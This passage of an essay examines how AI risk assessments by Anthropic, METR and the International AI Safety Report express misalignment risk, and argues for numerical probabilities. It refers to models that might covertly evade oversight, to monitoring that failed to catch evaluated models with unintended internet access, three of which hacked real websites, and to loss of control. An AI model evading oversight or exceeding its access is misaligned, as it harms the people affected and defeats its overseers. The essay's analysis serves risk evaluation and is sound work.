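Anthropic applies this to three kinds of misalignment. The table lists the levels from *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026).

| Kind of misalignment | Chance | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | high | low | low |
| Unknown, in many situations | very low | no level given | somewhat low |
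| Unknown, in particular situations | low for chance and harm combined | | low |

The report meets part of the standard because its definition and date are clear and readers can criticize each step separately. But it gives probabilities in words, which readers cannot multiply. If "low" means anywhere from 1% to 10%, the product of two "low" factors lies between 0.01% and 1%, a hundredfold range. Even rough numerical bands would let readers check whether the steps support the conclusion.

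Several steps also share an assumption. Anthropic's central claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight on purpose. If that is wrong, misalignment is more likely to have gone unnoticed and safeguards are also more likely to fail. Suppose there is a 10% chance that models have such capabilities, in which case the chance of serious misalignment and the chance that safeguards miss it are both 50%. Otherwise both are 1%. On average, each is 5.9%, and multiplying the averages gives 0.35%. But if the two are independent within each case, the chance of both is 2.5%, about seven times higher. Separate conditional estimates for each case would show this difference.

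Anthropic does allow for doubts about its own reasoning. According to the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, its claims taken together imply a very low risk, but Anthropic rates the risk as low rather than very low because of increased uncertainty. Raising the rating is right if it reflects expected harm. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the argument is sound and the risk is 0.01%, and a 10% chance that it is unsound and the risk is 1%. The mean risk is then about 0.11%, eleven times the figure from the sound argument. But a rating of "low" does not distinguish a small, well-understood risk, which more safeguards would help with, from a very small estimate based on a doubtful argument, which more testing would help with.

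Verbal ratings also lose information about changes over time. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary aimed at security specialists, notes that the rating for automated AI research stayed at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because the company's best task-based tests had reached their ceiling. A distribution would have shown the upper percentiles rising while the centre did not move. Anthropic also changed the definition of its threshold for automated research between reports. Estimates under both definitions would let readers separate a change in risk from a change in wording.

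The method's past misses matter here too, because much of the argument rests on not having observed worse behaviour. thezvi objects that Anthropic failed to notice 141,006 cases in which a model under evaluation had unintended access to the internet, including three in which it hacked real websites, until events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. Suppose the initial chance of a serious hidden problem is 10%. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1% if monitoring would catch such a problem 90% of the time, but only to about 5% if monitoring would catch it half the time. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing its failures, and estimating a detection rate from them would make the disclosure more useful.

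### What METR's reviews add

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims several times. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was "very low but not negligible", but called several of the supporting claims weak. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

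That review comes closer to the standard than a bare rating because it separates the best guess from the confidence behind it and gives the condition the guess depends on. If the risk is low because the models are limited, the rating will soon be out of date, since abilities change faster than the other factors. Jurkovic and colleagues still gave no number, so two organisations that both say "low" could differ tenfold in their estimates without either noticing. METR also based the review solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions.

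In November METR published a second review after much deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judges it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These are forecasts of different quantities, and one can change without the other. "Plausible" could mean 20% or 60%, and the difference matters because crossing the threshold is meant to trigger action.

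The evidence behind that judgement is mostly private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. Probabilities are more valuable when evidence has to stay private, because they disclose no trade secrets and still show how strongly the evidence influenced the people who saw it.

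Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that the field most needs a larger amount of concrete public evidence. Cotra also thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months, because nobody knows whether AI that improves itself will suddenly become far more powerful. Forecasters therefore have reason to publish a wide range with a long upper tail and to revise it often.

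### An international assessment without numbers

Government-backed assessments face a harder problem because their contributors must sign one text despite disagreeing. The first International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts under Yoshua Bengio produced in January 2025, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. According to the report, some of the experts consider this implausible, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest likelihood but take it seriously because it would be so severe.

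This shows disagreement that a single consensus rating would hide. But the passage gives no probabilities or dates for the three positions, so a government cannot tell whether "implausible" means one in a hundred or one in a million, or how many experts hold each view. The contributors could fix this without agreeing on a number. Each could submit anonymous estimates for fixed dates, and the report could print them all, as in the five-expert example.

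### Should policy use these probabilities at all?

In their July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan consider three ways to justify a probability of AI-caused extinction and find them all inadequate. Insurers can count past cases, but AI extinction has no suitable class of past cases. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physical theory, but no comparable theory of AI exists. Forecasters can use personal judgement, but nobody can measure their skill at judging events this rare. Kapoor and Narayanan also suspect that the published estimates are too high, since people who worry about AI risk are more likely to study it. They think governments need reasons the public can examine before imposing burdensome restrictions.

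There is a strong argument that skill at forecasting very unlikely events is hard to measure. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% probability to events whose true chance is 0.01%. About 300 independent questions of this kind would have to resolve without a single event before chance stopped being a plausible defence of the 1%. The near-zero correlation between accuracy and extinction estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) also supports this argument.

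Defenders of such probabilities reply that forecasters who avoid numbers still have to make a judgement. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued earlier in 2024 that a probability for a one-off event states a belief more clearly than a word such as "unlikely". Choosing which catastrophes to prepare for also takes at least a rough probability, as the dispute between Tetlock and Taleb showed. Anthropic's ratings, which use words instead of numbers, are less precise but still rely on judgement.

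Kapoor and Narayanan's recommendation also needs a range of probabilities, because they favour policies that make sense across all risk estimates, including very low ones. Suppose a policy would cut the chance of a $10 trillion loss by a tenth. If it costs $10 billion, it pays for itself only if the chance is above 1%, so the five experts would split over it. If it costs $500 million, the break-even chance is 0.05%, and even the least worried expert, at 0.1%, would support it. An analyst needs each expert's estimate to see that all five would support the $500 million policy. The average and the median would give opposite or undecided answers on the $10 billion policy, which is a good reason not to decide on an expensive policy from one summary figure.

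In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani took a position between preparing for superintelligence to remake society and defending things as they are. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving fast, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think slow adaptation by people and organisations will limit how fast AI affects society, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence. Building resilience is useful across a wide range of risk estimates, so the recommendation fits Kapoor and Narayanan's 2024 argument.

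### Wider ranges and one-way corrections

An honest range can be wide and still be useful, depending on the decision. Righetti's interval of 0.15% to 13% a year spans a factor of almost 90, but all of it is above 0.1%, so a government that will not tolerate a yearly risk above 0.1% can conclude that the risk is too high. That government could not decide from a much narrower interval of 0.05% to 0.2%, which includes values on both sides of its limit. Extra width does make a range less useful, which is why the interval score penalizes it, and a forecaster should widen a range only as far as past misses justify.

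Many AI forecasts have been too low, but that does not justify shifting every technology forecast towards faster progress instead of widening its range. In the XPT, such a shift would have made the climate forecasts worse. The superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Assuming 25% more progress would have cut the forecast to $3.60 and increased the error from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 2.1. The same correction would have raised their forecast for direct air capture from 32 to 40 times the actual volume.

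Such a shift can also fail within a single AI forecast. Moving the biological-risk panel's capability date forward would have improved its forecast, but raising the expected help to novices would have worsened the forecasts of the laboratory trial. Forecasters therefore have to correct each part of a risk estimate separately, based on that part's record.
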